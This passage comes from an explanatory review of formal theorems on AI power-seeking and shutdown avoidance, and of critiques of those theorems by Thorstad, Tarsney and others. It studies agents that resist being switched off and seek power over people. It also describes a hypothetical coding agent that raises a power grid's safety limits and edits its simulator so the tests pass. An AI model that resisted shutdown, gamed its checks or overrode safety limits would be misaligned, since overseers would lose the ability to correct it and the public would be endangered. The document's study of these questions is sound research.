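"At least one action" is a weak conclusion, since a robot that picks up a single fallen branch satisfies it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a much stronger result in a toy example called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of *m* bits and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. The agent can gain a unit of energy by burning a bit, which permanently ruins it, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. If the agent is indifferent to one region and the others contain at least *m* zeros, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of that region's bits.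 If the agent cares about the region, it turns bits there into 1s and burns what is left over, so at most one 0 remains. In both cases, anyone who lived in the region and liked its old pattern of bits would be worse off.

This result holds in the Bit Universe because energy is always useful there. The general theorem makes a similar assumption, that the extra resources lead to a strictly better outcome elsewhere. Most of the proof combines that assumption with the fact that more options never hurt. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems aren't difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They also point out that their agent reasons perfectly and stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes its own survival awkward to represent.

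The paper's theorem gives a condition under which a given utility function favors taking resources. It doesn't show how many utility functions meet that condition, so it doesn't prove the paper's conclusion that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to gather resources.

### POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) supplied a way of counting goals in Markov decision processes, and it leaves out resources. It defines an agent as having power in a state if the agent can do well from there by many different goals. A prisoner in a cell has little power because few goals are achievable from there.

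To measure this, choose a probability distribution *D* over reward functions, and average how well an optimal agent would do from state *s*:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) \;=\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big].$$

Here *V\** is the optimal value for the reward function *R*, and 𝔼 is the average over reward functions drawn from *D*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front turns a total over all future steps into something like an average per step, which keeps the result from growing without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

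Suppose a robot stands at the entrance of a building. One action switches it off for good. The other takes it into a hall with doors to a kitchen, a library and a workshop. It can't stay at the entrance or in the hall, and once it enters a room it stays there. The four end states are therefore Off, Kitchen, Library and Workshop. Each has a reward that the robot collects at every step from then on. Off has one because some goals, such as saving electricity, are best served by a robot that is off.

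Each state's reward is drawn at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. From Off, or from any state that leads only to Off, the robot gets Off's reward, which averages 1/2, so the POWER of these states is 1/2. From the hall, the robot picks the best of three rooms. The largest of *n* uniform draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the hall's POWER is 3/4.

These numbers depend on *D*. If *D* always gives Off a reward of 1 and everything else 0, then Off has a POWER of 1 and the hall has 0. Such a distribution is somewhat contrived, but the definition of POWER allows it. Claiming that the hall is the more powerful place therefore requires a statement about distributions in general.

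### What "most reward functions" means

The solution is to group reward functions by permutation. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by shuffling its rewards among the states. Within each orbit, one can then count how many reward functions make going to the hall better than switching off, and how many make it worse.

There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states, one to each. Without discounting, only the reward of the end state the robot reaches matters, because the robot spends almost all of its time there. Off has the reward 4 in six of the assignments, and in those the robot should switch itself off. In the other 18, one of the rooms has the reward 4, and the robot should go to the hall.

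The actual orbit is larger, because the definition shuffles rewards over all the states, including the entrance and the hall. Six different rewards over six states give 720 permutations. The robot only passes through the entrance and the hall, so their rewards don't affect which choice is best. Going to the hall is best for 540 permutations and not for the other 180, which is the same ratio as before.

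In general, let *f* and *g* be two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as whether the hall is optimal and whether Off is optimal. Turner and colleagues write *f* ≥ₘₒₛₜ *g* if, for every reward function *R*,

$$\#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : f(R') > g(R')\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : f(R') < g(R')\}.$$

The same definition works for distributions over reward functions, which one can also permute. Orbit members for which *f* equals *g* aren't counted, and the condition still holds if the remaining members split evenly. For example, a reward function that gives every state a 5 has an orbit with one member. Since *f* equals *g* for that member, the count is 0 to 0 and the condition holds. "Most" therefore means "at least half of the members for which *f* and *g* differ".

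The definition also contains no probabilities. It counts every permutation equally, whether or not an engineer would ever write down the resulting reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the ones they choose are not a random sample from an orbit.

### The main theorem

The hall wins because it offers everything that switching off offers, under different labels, and more. The theorem makes this precise in terms of an agent's long-run options, which are the shares of time it could end up spending in each state. The robot's options are "all of the time in Off", "all of the time in Kitchen" and so on, but in other environments an option could also be "half of the time in each of two places".

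One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. Swapping Off and Kitchen turns "always in Off" into "always in Kitchen", so the hall's options contain a copy of the options that switching off leads to. The environment must have this symmetry, and no option outside the two sets may share a state with an option inside them.

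If those conditions hold, then for most reward functions, in the sense of the vote, an agent that maximizes its average reward per step finds its best option in the larger set. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Take a reward function *R* for which the smaller set contains a best option and the larger set doesn't.
2. Swap the rewards of the paired states and leave all the others alone. The copy of the old best option, which lies in the larger set, now earns what the old best option used to earn.
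3. The options in the smaller set now earn what their copies earned under *R*. Those copies fell short of the best then, so the options in the smaller set fall short now.
4. Options outside both sets earn the same as before. The larger set now contains a best option and the smaller one doesn't.
5. Different reward functions stay different after the swap. So each reward function that favors the smaller set has its own partner, in the same orbit, that favors the larger set.

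For the robot, swapping Off and Kitchen pairs each of the six assignments that put the 4 on Off with one that puts it on Kitchen. This proves that at least as many assignments favor the hall as favor Off. The actual count is 18 to 6, but a single swap isn't enough to prove that. The theorem also shows that at least one orbit has a strict majority if the larger set has an option that the copy doesn't use and some reward function makes that option the single best one.

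A corollary covers shutdown. If an agent could stay forever in more than one state, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in one of the others. This applies to a particular spot on the kitchen floor as much as to the shutdown state, Off. But a robot can cross that spot and move on. It can't leave Off, so avoiding Off as a final state means never entering it. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man, where moving toward a nearby ghost leads to one "game over" state and moving away keeps thousands of outcomes within reach.

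Because the theorem counts states, its result can depend on how a modeler describes the world. Suppose the modeler cares where the robot is standing when its power goes out, and replaces Off with four off states that the robot can choose from. Then four of the seven end states are off states, and most reward functions favor switching off, even though the building is the same.

The result also relies on ignoring discounting. If the robot cares only about the very next step (γ = 0), it compares the reward of Off with the reward of the hall, and each is higher in half of the permutations. A separate theorem works for every discount factor, but it requires a copy that matches step by step. The robot's building doesn't meet this requirement, since Off is one step away and the rooms are two steps away. It would if the robot had to go through a corridor to reach Off, because the corridor would then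 match the hall and Off would match the kitchen.

Optimal agents do not seek POWER by definition, even though POWER is average optimal value, because an action can lead to more POWER and still be the wrong choice for most goals. Suppose one route is worth 9, 2 and 2 under three different goals, and another is worth 3 under each. The first has the higher average, but the second is better for two of the three goals. Turner and colleagues construct an environment with this property where, with uniform random rewards, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the action that leads to less POWER is optimal twice as often. At a fork like the robot's, where the two branches share no end states, the symmetry guarantees that the larger branch tends both to lead to more POWER and to be optimal more often.

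These results concern optimal policies in a finite environment that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues write that their results don't mathematically prove that superintelligent AI systems would seek power. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. POWER doesn't measure influence over anybody. The robot has more POWER in the hall than in Off, but this doesn't leave anyone else in the building with less. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results that rely on substantial assumptions about goals or environments can give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis.

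### Agents that don't optimize

Real systems rarely find the best policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) observed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the proof relies on the fact that swapping two rewards changes the decision, and barely uses optimality.

In this version, a decision-maker takes an input θ, which can be a utility function or any other setting that can be permuted, and picks outcomes with probabilities that depend on θ. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes. The decision-maker is retargetable from *A* to *B* in *n* ways if there are *n* permutations such that, whenever θ makes *A* more likely than *B*, each permutation of θ makes *B* more likely than *A*. The permuted inputs must all be different, and all must be inputs the decision-maker could have. The theorem is that every orbit then contains at least *n* times as many inputs that favor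 *B* as inputs that favor *A*.

The robot has three such swaps, because Off can trade rewards with each of the three rooms:

| | Off | Kitchen | Library | Workshop | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Switch off |
| Off and Kitchen swapped | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Go to the hall |
| Off and Library swapped | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Go to the hall |
| Off and Workshop swapped | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Go to the hall |

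Each of the six assignments that favor Off gives three that favor the hall, and all 18 are different, so the theorem recovers the full ratio of 3 to 1. In general, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of each orbit favors *B* or is indifferent. This settled the earlier paper's question of whether a million symmetries guarantee a stronger tendency than one.

Many ways of deciding are retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for agents that choose better outcomes with higher probability, for agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and for satisficers, which pick at random among all outcomes that are good enough. Agents that minimize reward are also retargetable. A robot that always chooses the worst outcome avoids Off in 18 of the 24 assignments, because Off has the lowest reward in only six.

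Even a robot that ignores its rewards and picks one of the four end states at random avoids Off three quarters of the time. A robot that instead acts at random, by flipping a coin at the entrance, avoids Off only half of the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. So the tendency to avoid Off comes from the number of outcomes on each side and from the robot's ability to reach the one it picks.

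The conclusion can also be weaker than it sounds, as with a satisficer that accepts any reward of 3 or more. In 12 of the 24 assignments, Off has a reward of 1 or 2, and the robot never chooses it. In the other 12, Off is one of two acceptable outcomes, and the robot switches itself off half the time. No assignment makes Off more likely than the rooms, which is all the theorem requires.

Retargetability is still a real assumption, since a program doesn't have it if it always does the same thing or isn't capable enough. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game about exploring a temple, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room. Rewards in other rooms therefore can't affect what it learns, and permuting the rewards won't make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, is probably retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become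 more retargetable as they improve, because people want methods they can use for many tasks. This is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem.

The theorem's prediction also depends on what the agent's goals are about. Suppose the character at the start of the game has five possible actions, and all of them are fatal except climbing down the ladder. Most reward functions over final outcomes favor the ladder, because more outcomes are available to a living character, but most reward functions over the actions themselves favor one of the four fatal actions. Someone who wants to apply the theorem to a real system has to know which kind of goal the system has, and the theorem doesn't provide that information.

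### Goals that fit the training data

Training is supposed to select goals, so a trained agent's goal isn't a random member of an orbit. Krakovna and Kramar try to take this into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behavior. When the coin is somewhere else, the trained agent ignores it and runs to the end.

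Suppose the agent arrives in a situation that never came up in training, where one action shuts it down. The theorem assumes that the agent cannot reach any training state from there, that rewards are never negative, and that the discount factor is high enough. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of unseen states, so swapping them yields another goal that fits the training data. If shutting down is optimal under one goal, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent could keep returning to makes it prefer to stay on, because it would collect the shutdown state's reward only once but the other state's reward many times. If there are *n* states it could keep returning to, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 percent when *n* is nine.

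A state qualifies if the agent's expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted, is more than one. In the robot's building, a room takes two steps to reach, so the discounted number of visits is γ/(1 − γ). This is 9 when γ is 0.9, and it exceeds one whenever γ is above 0.5.

Turner and colleagues let the agent collect the shutdown state's reward at every later step, while Krakovna and Kramar let it do so only once. With the rewards 1 to 4 again, γ at 0.9 and a reward of 0 for the hall, Off is worth at most 4 under the second rule, while the best room is worth at least 3 × 9 = 27. The robot therefore avoids shutdown in all 24 assignments instead of 18. But if the rewards are −1 to −4, which the theorem excludes, Off is worth at least −4 and the best room at most −9, so the robot switches itself off in all 24.

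One step in the proof would need more care in a machine-checked version. Krakovna and Kramar argue that swapping the rewards of unseen states leaves a goal compatible with training, because it doesn't change the rewards the agent received in training. But the agent might have been able to move from a training state into an unseen one. If a swap puts a huge reward in that unseen state, staying in the training states is no longer optimal, so the new goal doesn't fit the agent's training behavior. The argument works if "optimal" compares only the rewards within the training states, or if the agent had no way to leave them, and a Lean version would have to choose one of these assumptions.

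To turn a share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it uniformly at random from the compatible set. This requires an upper limit on rewards, since there is no uniform distribution over an unbounded range, but that limit is easy to add. Random selection is harder to defend. Training may favor simple goals, or goals that resemble what the agent has already learned, and the theorem doesn't show how an agent with such goals would respond to shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among the assumptions they would like later work to relax.

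### Objectives that are slightly wrong

A theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) is about bad outcomes in general and doesn't mention power. The paper considers a designer whose true preferences are too complicated to write down. An agent instead gets a proxy, a simpler reward function that contains some information about the true one. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy that scores best on the proxy. Both reward functions are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent reached it.

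Their example is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software, with a proxy that counts outages and failed tests. Most outages happen because a safety system shuts equipment down when a sensor reading is too high. The agent raises the limits, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best average performance, judged by the designer's true preferences, that an agent could achieve if it chose its policy knowing nothing about the environment or those preferences. A robot with such a policy would mostly fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the average performance of a highly capable agent that maximizes a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. They expect this to be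 much worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to pursue an arbitrary goal. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below some threshold *v* between the two baselines.

The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information that the proxy must contain to avoid this:

$$\text{bits needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[\,v \log_2\frac{v}{w} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-w}\,\right].$$

Here *w* is the average result of maximizing an unrelated reward function, plus half a standard deviation. Each outcome is assigned the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and *p* is the highest of these averages.

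The factor 1/*p* arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose the outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups and the environment makes only one group attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. Since the designer can't tell which group it will be, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in nearly all 1,000 groups, and doing so takes some information for each group.

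Whether the total is prohibitive depends on *p*, *v* and *w*. If *v* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.01, the bracket comes to about 2.3 bits. With *p* at one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That would be a lot to write by hand. A large set of human feedback could easily take up more space, though much of it would be repetitive. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying even one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of safe outcomes. These are rough guesses, and the theorem can't confirm them.

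The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution. Knowing that one blackout is bad would then reveal nothing about another that starts a second later. This assumption has the same effect as counting orbits, since independent and identically distributed rewards make every permutation equally likely. It also rules out generalization, which is how people and neural networks learn preferences from a limited number of examples.

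Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, in which outcomes form clusters, with equal rewards inside each cluster and independent rewards across clusters. The formula stays the same, except that *p* now refers to the most attainable cluster. They argue that *p* could remain tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. That seems doubtful for broad clusters. A capable agent could almost always keep the grid running much as it does today, so if that is one of the clusters, *p* is close to 1 and the theorem requires only a few bits. They claim in the abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but the proofs cover such an objective only if its outcomes meet these conditions.

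A third, more encouraging theorem concerns an agent that doesn't fully maximize the proxy and is penalized for moving away from the policies that are best for an agent that knows nothing. If some of those policies can turn out better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a strength of optimization at which the agent does better than the harmless baseline. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning. The theorem proves that a safe and useful strength exists for some proxy, but it gives no method for finding that strength in a real system, where too much optimization could be catastrophic.

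## Do those theorems support the argument that AI systems will seek power?

The argument from power-seeking is that AI agents with many different goals will want power, and that by getting it they will permanently take control of the future from humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses Carlsmith's version, whose premises begin with people building highly capable AI agents and end with a catastrophe. Two premises in between rely on instrumental convergence. One is that misaligned agents are much easier to build than aligned ones, and the other is that some misaligned agents will seek power over people.

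### How strong a claim the argument needs

Thorstad splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually care about several things. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

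Goal Pursuit is still too weak for the argument, since someone who works for a salary also pursues money. According to Thorstad, the argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue such things so far that succeeding would permanently disempower humanity.

That may be slightly more than the argument needs, because Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power on a large scale, which could be true even if most agents were restrained. Tarsney writes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But this weaker claim is about probability, and the theorems only count permutations of reward functions, without showing how likely any of them is.

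The theorems also account for the bank example. A reward function covers everything an agent cares about, so an agent with scruples has one that gives robbery a very low reward. The theorems include such agents in the count, as a minority. The dispute is about whether that count is a good guide to the agents people will build.

### From keeping options open to taking over

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raised five objections to two sets of theorems, one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and the other by Turner and colleagues. The 2026 version covers only the theorems of Turner and colleagues and makes three objections. Two are from the 2024 version, and the third combines earlier points about designers and morality. The 2026 version no longer separately lists the "wise fool problem", the objection that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but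 too simple to understand why they shouldn't. It also adds a reply to informal arguments for expecting misalignment.

The first remaining objection is that the theorems are about staying on and keeping options open, which isn't the conclusion the argument needs. Thorstad thinks they are most naturally used to show that an agent with catastrophic goals would resist shutdown. That is a reply to people who think we could simply switch such an agent off, but it is no reason to expect catastrophic goals in the first place. POWER measures how well an agent can achieve goals in general, so an agent that wants to save the whales may seek it too. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

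A reader of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's blog post about the theorems, went further and suggested presenting the theorems as good news, because agents that keep their options open should avoid irreversible changes. Turner replied that agents in such models keep options only until they use them. The robot from the earlier example goes to the hall, then enters one of the rooms and never comes out.

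The best reply to Thorstad is that the shutdown result covers most reward functions, including ones that look harmless, so it doesn't assume catastrophic goals. An agent with a harmless goal and a reason to stay on has a conflict with anyone who wants to switch it off, and this may give it a reason to control those people. If the only way to stop it is to pull one cable, it only has to guard that cable, but if any of a million people could stop it, it may want power over all of them. The theorems don't cover the step from avoiding shutdown to controlling people, because their models contain no people who react to what the agent does.

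John Wentworth, who reviewed the blog post, traced this gap to the use of Markov decision processes. Each state describes the whole world as a single object, so the model has no separate resources and no rivals who compete for them. He preferred to start from a model that divides the world into parts. In a strategy game, for example, players can build or destroy almost anything given time, so what matters in the long run is mainly how much each player has of a few resources. Players with very different long-term aims would all compete for those resources. Turner agreed with the criticism. Wentworth's version sounds closer to what people fear, but he only sketched it and didn't prove anything.

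In the 2024 paper, Thorstad also proposed a simple fix for the Bit Universe of Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Designers could give the region where people live a high weight in the agent's utility function, so that resources would flow into it. But the agent would still fill that region with 1s, whatever the people there preferred. The weight helps only if the agent also values the right things there, and giving an agent the right values is the original problem.

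### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that the danger may be easy to remove. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favor going there. In the robot's building, we could replace Off with ten dreams. A dream then has the highest of the 13 rewards in 10 cases out of 13.

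If real agents would behave this way, developers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they wouldn't, that is presumably because the dreams are all much alike and a sophisticated agent would value them about equally. But then the number of states, which made shutdown look unattractive, doesn't matter much.

One could defend the theorems by counting only differences that agents are likely to care about. An agent that wants paperclips cares what happens in the factory but not which sheep it counts, so Dreamland would be a single outcome and the world outside would still contain many. This defense is reasonable, but it requires assumptions about what agents want, and the original theorem was attractive because it seemed to need none. Dreamland would also be a poor fix in practice, because an agent does no work there and its developers would keep training it until it stopped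 going.

### Values an agent could have had

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permuted versions of them. Those versions matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

Suppose Thorstad meets an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. A crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 permutations of these values, the same number in which the robot avoids shutdown. Nobody would conclude from this that Thorstad is likely to commit a crime, or that he is lucky not to want to. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the share of permutations that favor a crime without making him any more dangerous.

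This objection seems to me too strong as a verdict on AI agents only if training is a much weaker influence than upbringing.

Human nature and upbringing normally make people decent, and whether training does the same for AI systems is an empirical question. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem partly answers the objection, because it permutes only the rewards that training left open. But it assumes that training picks at random among the remaining goals, an assumption Thorstad would presumably also reject.

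Thorstad's own evidence about training comes from language models. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumors so it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. He accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, for example by valuing green tea slightly too much. But he thinks a catastrophe requires an agent that barely minds disempowering people, or one that values something else enough to outweigh its objection to doing so.

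GPT-4o's answer shows that a model can recognize what people would object to. It is weaker evidence of how an agent behaves during a long task when nobody asks it a moral question.

### Merging the rooms

Dreamland works by changing the list of states. We can also change the list for the robot's building, in the other direction, though the calculation below is not from any of these papers. With the original four end states, the assignments of rewards favored the hall by 3 to 1. If we leave the building unchanged but describe the three rooms as one end state, Indoors, only two end states remain. Each has the higher reward in half of the assignments, so the hall no longer has an advantage.

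With *n* indoor end states and *k* off states, all with different rewards, the share of assignments that favor the hall is *n*/(*n* + *k*):

| Description | Off states | Indoor states | Share favoring the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Rooms merged | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 100 spots in each room | 1 | 300 | 300/301 |
| Off replaced by ten dreams | 10 | 3 | 3/13 |

The theorem's symmetry conditions don't prevent this. After the merger, the hall's options still contain a copy of Off, and the two sides still share no states with anything else. But now Off also contains a copy of the hall's only option, so the theorem applies in both directions and the result is a tie. The conditions guarantee a correct comparison for a given list of states, but whoever builds the model chooses that list.

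That choice amounts to an assumption about goals. A goal that assigns 2 to Off and 1 to every room has four members in its orbit over the four end states. One assigns the 2 to Off, and the other three assign it to a room. An agent with one of those three goals prefers one room to the other two. If the agent could never care which room it is in, those three goals aren't possible and shouldn't be counted.

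Turner argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that the modeler doesn't get to choose the list of states, because the format of the AI system's observations and the way the environment works determine it. He accepts that optimal players would tend to die immediately if Pac-Man's "game over" screen were really 5 googolplex different states, but it isn't for any system that receives the ordinary screen. By this standard, merging the rooms into one state is correct for a robot that can only sense whether it is indoors, but a mistake for a robot with a camera.

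Under the same post, also published as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a commenter named Adam objected that people still choose the format. Turner replied that there doesn't have to be one right format, and that to predict what an agent will do, one should consider the formats developers might use and the goals they might assign in each. He found it plausible that the choice of format makes little difference in practice, but didn't claim to have shown it.

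Another commenter, ofer, raised a case that suggests it can make a large difference. In this case, a chatbot's state is all the text so far, and nothing can interrupt the chatbot. If it can write any of 10 messages in each of three turns, 1,000 conversations are possible, and each opening message leads to 100 of them. Each opening message is therefore optimal for the same share of reward functions. That includes any message that would hack the customer's computer. Turner agreed that optimal agents have no tendency to seek power in this model, however much damage the text could do in the world.

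Turner's answer makes the count objective, but it may count differences that are irrelevant to the system's goals, because a format determines only which differences the system can detect. For example, a camera produces a huge number of slightly different pictures of the same kitchen, and hardly any goal that a developer would train a robot to pursue depends on which one it sees.

### Power without knowing the goal

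Tarsney, responding partly to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, tries to find what is right in the idea of instrumental convergence. In his model, an agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and each path through the tree ends in one of at least three outcomes. At any point, each strategy available to the agent gives it a lottery, which is a probability for every outcome. A position gives an agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

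He models ignorance about goals with a "random agent", which maximizes expected utility and has a randomly drawn utility function. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, must not rule out any range of utility functions, and must have no chance of producing an agent that values all outcomes equally. Nothing else about it matters, so his results hold for every distribution that meets these conditions. He then compares four definitions of power:

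| Definition | Position A gives more power than B if | A random agent is |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and more | more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | A offers all of B's lotteries with room to adjust each one in every direction | almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabeling outcomes | at least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabeling outcomes | more likely to choose A |

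Gallow worries that claims like these are true almost by definition. Tarsney replies that they have consequences for behavior. If A gives more power than B in the sense of interiority, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach A. The results also apply to survival, under a mild idealization. An agent that survives could usually do nothing, which would have the same effect as being destroyed, so survival offers it every lottery that destruction would, and normally others too.

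This kind of result depends less on how one lists the outcomes. Suppose the robot's hall has its own off switch. The robot can then still switch off after entering, so if we ignore the short delay, entering the hall is no worse than switching off at the entrance, whatever the robot's goal. With three separate rooms, the hall is better for 18 of the 24 assignments and equally good for the other six. With the rooms merged, it is better for one of the two assignments and equally good for the other. Merging the rooms changes how often the hall is better but never makes it worse. The result would fail if people reacted to the robot's decision to stay on, as the robber did to the clerk who had the combination.

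But real choices rarely have this form, since most of them close off something. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents tend to choose. To see how his proof works with four outcomes, suppose a traveler will be sent to one of four cities. One ticket lets her rule out a city, and the other three are then equally likely. Another lets her pick a favorite, which she gets with probability 1/2, while each of the others has probability 1/6.

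Suppose she gets a utility of 1 from a city she likes and 0 from one she hates. If she likes three of the cities and hates one, crossing out the bad city gives her an expected utility of 1, and picking a good one gives her 5/6. If she likes only one city, picking it gives her 1/2, and crossing out another gives her 1/3. Which ticket gives more power therefore depends on whether travelers tend to like many cities or few, and the conditions on a random agent allow either.

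The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximizes expected utility, whatever its goals. Tarsney adds that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change their value only slightly. If future agents have a good chance of getting such power, most will be tempted to seek it unless they would have to give up a lot or their prospects are already very good. If they live among many other powerful agents, as people do today, instrumental convergence may predict little about them.

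Thorstad's objection about permuted values doesn't apply to absolute power, since agents with excellent values would also find it useful. But having absolute power doesn't always mean taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends orders a pizza, and each is so deferential that any of them could get any toppings by asking, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. People become rivals for power when they want different things and refuse to give way.

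The description of outcomes matters here too. An agent that wants a future in which people never lost control can't bring it about by first seizing control from them. If outcomes include how they came about, seizing power always rules some of them out. Tarsney acknowledges that absolute power may be impossible if one describes outcomes in enough detail.

### What reward does in training

On May 16, 2023, Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He considered it irrelevant because it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and he referred readers to his post *Reward is not the optimization target*.

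The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In actual training, reward is often a signal that an algorithm uses to adjust a neural network, making whatever led to high reward more likely. The network may learn to pursue something that went along with reward, or may have no particular goal. Turner doesn't expect training to produce agents that value reward above all else. His test is whether an agent would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward, such as taking the reward for eating pizza without getting the pizza.

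A robot rewarded for reaching the kitchen might have learned to follow the smell of coffee. If it never entered the library during training, the library's reward had no effect on it, so changing that reward in the written reward function wouldn't change the robot. Under the theorem, the changed function would still count as a different goal.

Turner later limited the claim to methods that adjust a network directly from the rewards it receives, without using a model of the environment to plan. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The theorems better fit an agent that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest reward.

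In the same note, Turner wrote that his work with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically. Their theorem doesn't require the agent to want reward, or even to have goals. One of their examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses *A* if the number is 1 and *B* otherwise. The rule is retargetable because swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the choice to *B*. The input can also be the reward function that developers use in training, with the trained system's behavior as the output. The theorem then applies however reward shapes the network, as long as permuting the rewards changes the behavior in the required way.

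This answers Turner's objection in principle, but somebody has to show that real training meets the condition. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change what that person cares about. Thorstad replied in 2024 that the speculation goes well beyond anything they prove. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concludes only that highly retargetable training methods *may* eventually produce agents that seek power over people.

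Retargetability also doesn't resolve the objection about permuted values. The theorem still gives all permutations equal weight, but a company training a chatbot is more likely to reward helpful answers than insults.

### What the dispute is about

None of these critics has claimed to find a mistake in the proofs. Thorstad restates the theorems and accepts them, and Turner still calls his results correct. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah did find an error in the original blog post, but it was in the interpretation. Turner had misread one of his own results, which was part of why he wrote without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power.

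The disagreements are about whether POWER represents power over people, whether the states in a model represent things that agents care about, and whether a permuted reward function represents a goal that training could produce. Proving every theorem in Lean would not settle any of them.

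## What has been proved about corrigibility and shutdown?

The power-seeking theorems cover agents whose goals nobody chose with shutdown in mind. Designers might avoid the problem by choosing a goal that makes an agent accept correction. Soares and colleagues looked for such a goal in 2015 and didn't find one. Later papers prove that such a goal is hard to find, or propose one and prove that it works in some model.

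Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
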